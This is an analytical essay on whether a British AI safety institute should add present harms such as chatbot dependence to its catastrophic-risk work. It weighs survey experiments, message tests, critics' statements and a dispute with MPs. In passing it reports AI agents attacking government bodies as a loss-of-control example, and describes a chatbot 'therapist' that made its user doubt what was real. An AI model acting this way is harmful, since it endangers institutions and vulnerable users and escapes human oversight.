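People who work on present harms have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. Some people who worry about extinction fear that work on present harms will come to dominate their field.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the first complaint holds among the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

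Participants in three of the groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about threats to human existence, another about present harms, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

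As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

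This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further and says the study shows that the complaint about distraction "simply is not true". But the complaint is often about institutions, and the experiments measured only individuals' survey answers. Even if people can worry about bioweapons and chatbots at once, an institute's engineer can't work on both at the same time.

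*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes much the same distinction. It accepts the findings as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. To answer it, researchers would need records of budgets, staff time or meetings from before and after an institute changed its priorities. They would also need to look for distraction in the opposite direction, since the argument from focus is that present harms will distract people from catastrophes.

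The experiments provide even less evidence about emotional dependence, because the present harms participants worried about most were ones like bias, misinformation and job losses.

### Whether everyday harms build support for oversight

Some people who fear catastrophe want institutions to pay more attention to everyday harms, because they think voters will demand controls on AI only if they see how it affects their own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument to campaigners. It argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. A parent can much more easily imagine a chatbot playing a role in a teenager's suicide. The paper cites search data showing almost no public interest in AI regulation until stories about such suicides appeared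 in August 2025.

Researchers tested the idea on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Having to choose keeps people from calling everything important, as they tend to do with ratings.

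People found messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk least compelling. But messages about mental health also did poorly, partly because of one about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling.

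These results don't clearly favour work on psychological harm, since an institute that chose its subjects by public concern would study unemployment first. Concern about children supports such work better, because many of the worries about them involve chatbots. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Among all respondents, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

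The message test also measured what people found compelling, not what they did, and the British institute's petition experiments suggest that the two can easily differ. People could find a message about children more compelling in every comparison and still not write to their MP.

Events have since weakened the claim that warnings of extinction can't move the public. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes growing pressure on the British government to legislate and links it to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and to reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Those attacks gave people a concrete example of loss of control, which the 2025 messages lacked.

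Even if work on everyday harms builds public support, that support may not extend to work on catastrophic risk. A father who is angry about a companion app might want Ofcom to ban it for children, and lose interest once it does. Campaigners would have to persuade him that the same companies also need monitoring for bioweapons risks. The institute can't make that case for them, because it is part of the civil service and shouldn't choose its research to help a campaign. It can publish sound evidence that campaigners then use, but that is a much weaker reason to widen its remit.

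### Whether a narrow institute loses legitimacy

A public body also needs people to believe that it works for them. When the British institute changed its name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that it would no longer look at bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported his warning that a narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and saw a real risk that inaction would turn public opinion against AI.

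Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". AI Now, an American research institute, objected instead to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that using frontier models in defence could itself threaten national security, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

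None of these critics was talking about dependence on chatbots. Birtwistle's prediction was also about people turning against AI, not against the institute. Nearly two years later, the prime minister has read the institute's advice aloud to a parliamentary committee, which suggests that its standing with ministers is higher than ever. The public may not share ministers' trust, but the institute has not obviously lost its authority because of the renaming.

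In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues for a broad safety agenda on grounds that don't depend on a public backlash. She and Balint Gyevnar examined 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. She argues that a broad agenda brings in software engineers, ethicists and specialists in how people use computers, who might otherwise think safety isn't their concern. Visible short-term benefits can also "legitimize and sustain" spending on long-term risks. For example, a minister defending the institute's budget could more easily point to a chatbot that no longer encourages delusions than prove that the institute had prevented a pandemic.

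She also answers the objection that fear of extinction focuses attention and funding. She thinks this focus is valuable until it crowds out other useful research or erodes trust. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when an institute of 100 people would reach that point. A small institute has less freedom than a research field to add ethicists without losing engineers.

Some critics of AI companies wouldn't want the institute's help. Chen (2023) warned in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that treating present harms as a safety issue could reduce them to audits, standards and reporting requirements, and leave the companies' business models untouched. With companion apps, the worry would be that the institute measures how often a chatbot pleads with its users while nobody asks whether a company should earn more the longer a lonely person uses its app. The institute can't answer that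 question, but its test could make ministers feel they had dealt with the problem.

### The autumn debate about the institute's purpose

In the autumn of 2026 people also questioned what the institute was for. Breese described British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harms, including those to mental health. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew, though she credited it with keeping Britain informed about American and Chinese developments.

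MPs had a more basic complaint: they couldn't get a meeting. In July the Business and Trade Committee asked to see the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when Parliament was in recess for the party conferences. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for a reply within eight days.

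The delay may simply have been poor scheduling, but it is a useful warning that directors' time is limited, which is easy to miss when counting engineers. If the institute became known for work on dependence, the committees that deal with health, education and culture would want to question its directors too, as would charities, bereaved families and journalists. The same few people brief the prime minister on loss of control. Ten psychologists could do their research without taking anyone off the bioweapons team, but they would need their own senior person to answer for it in public.
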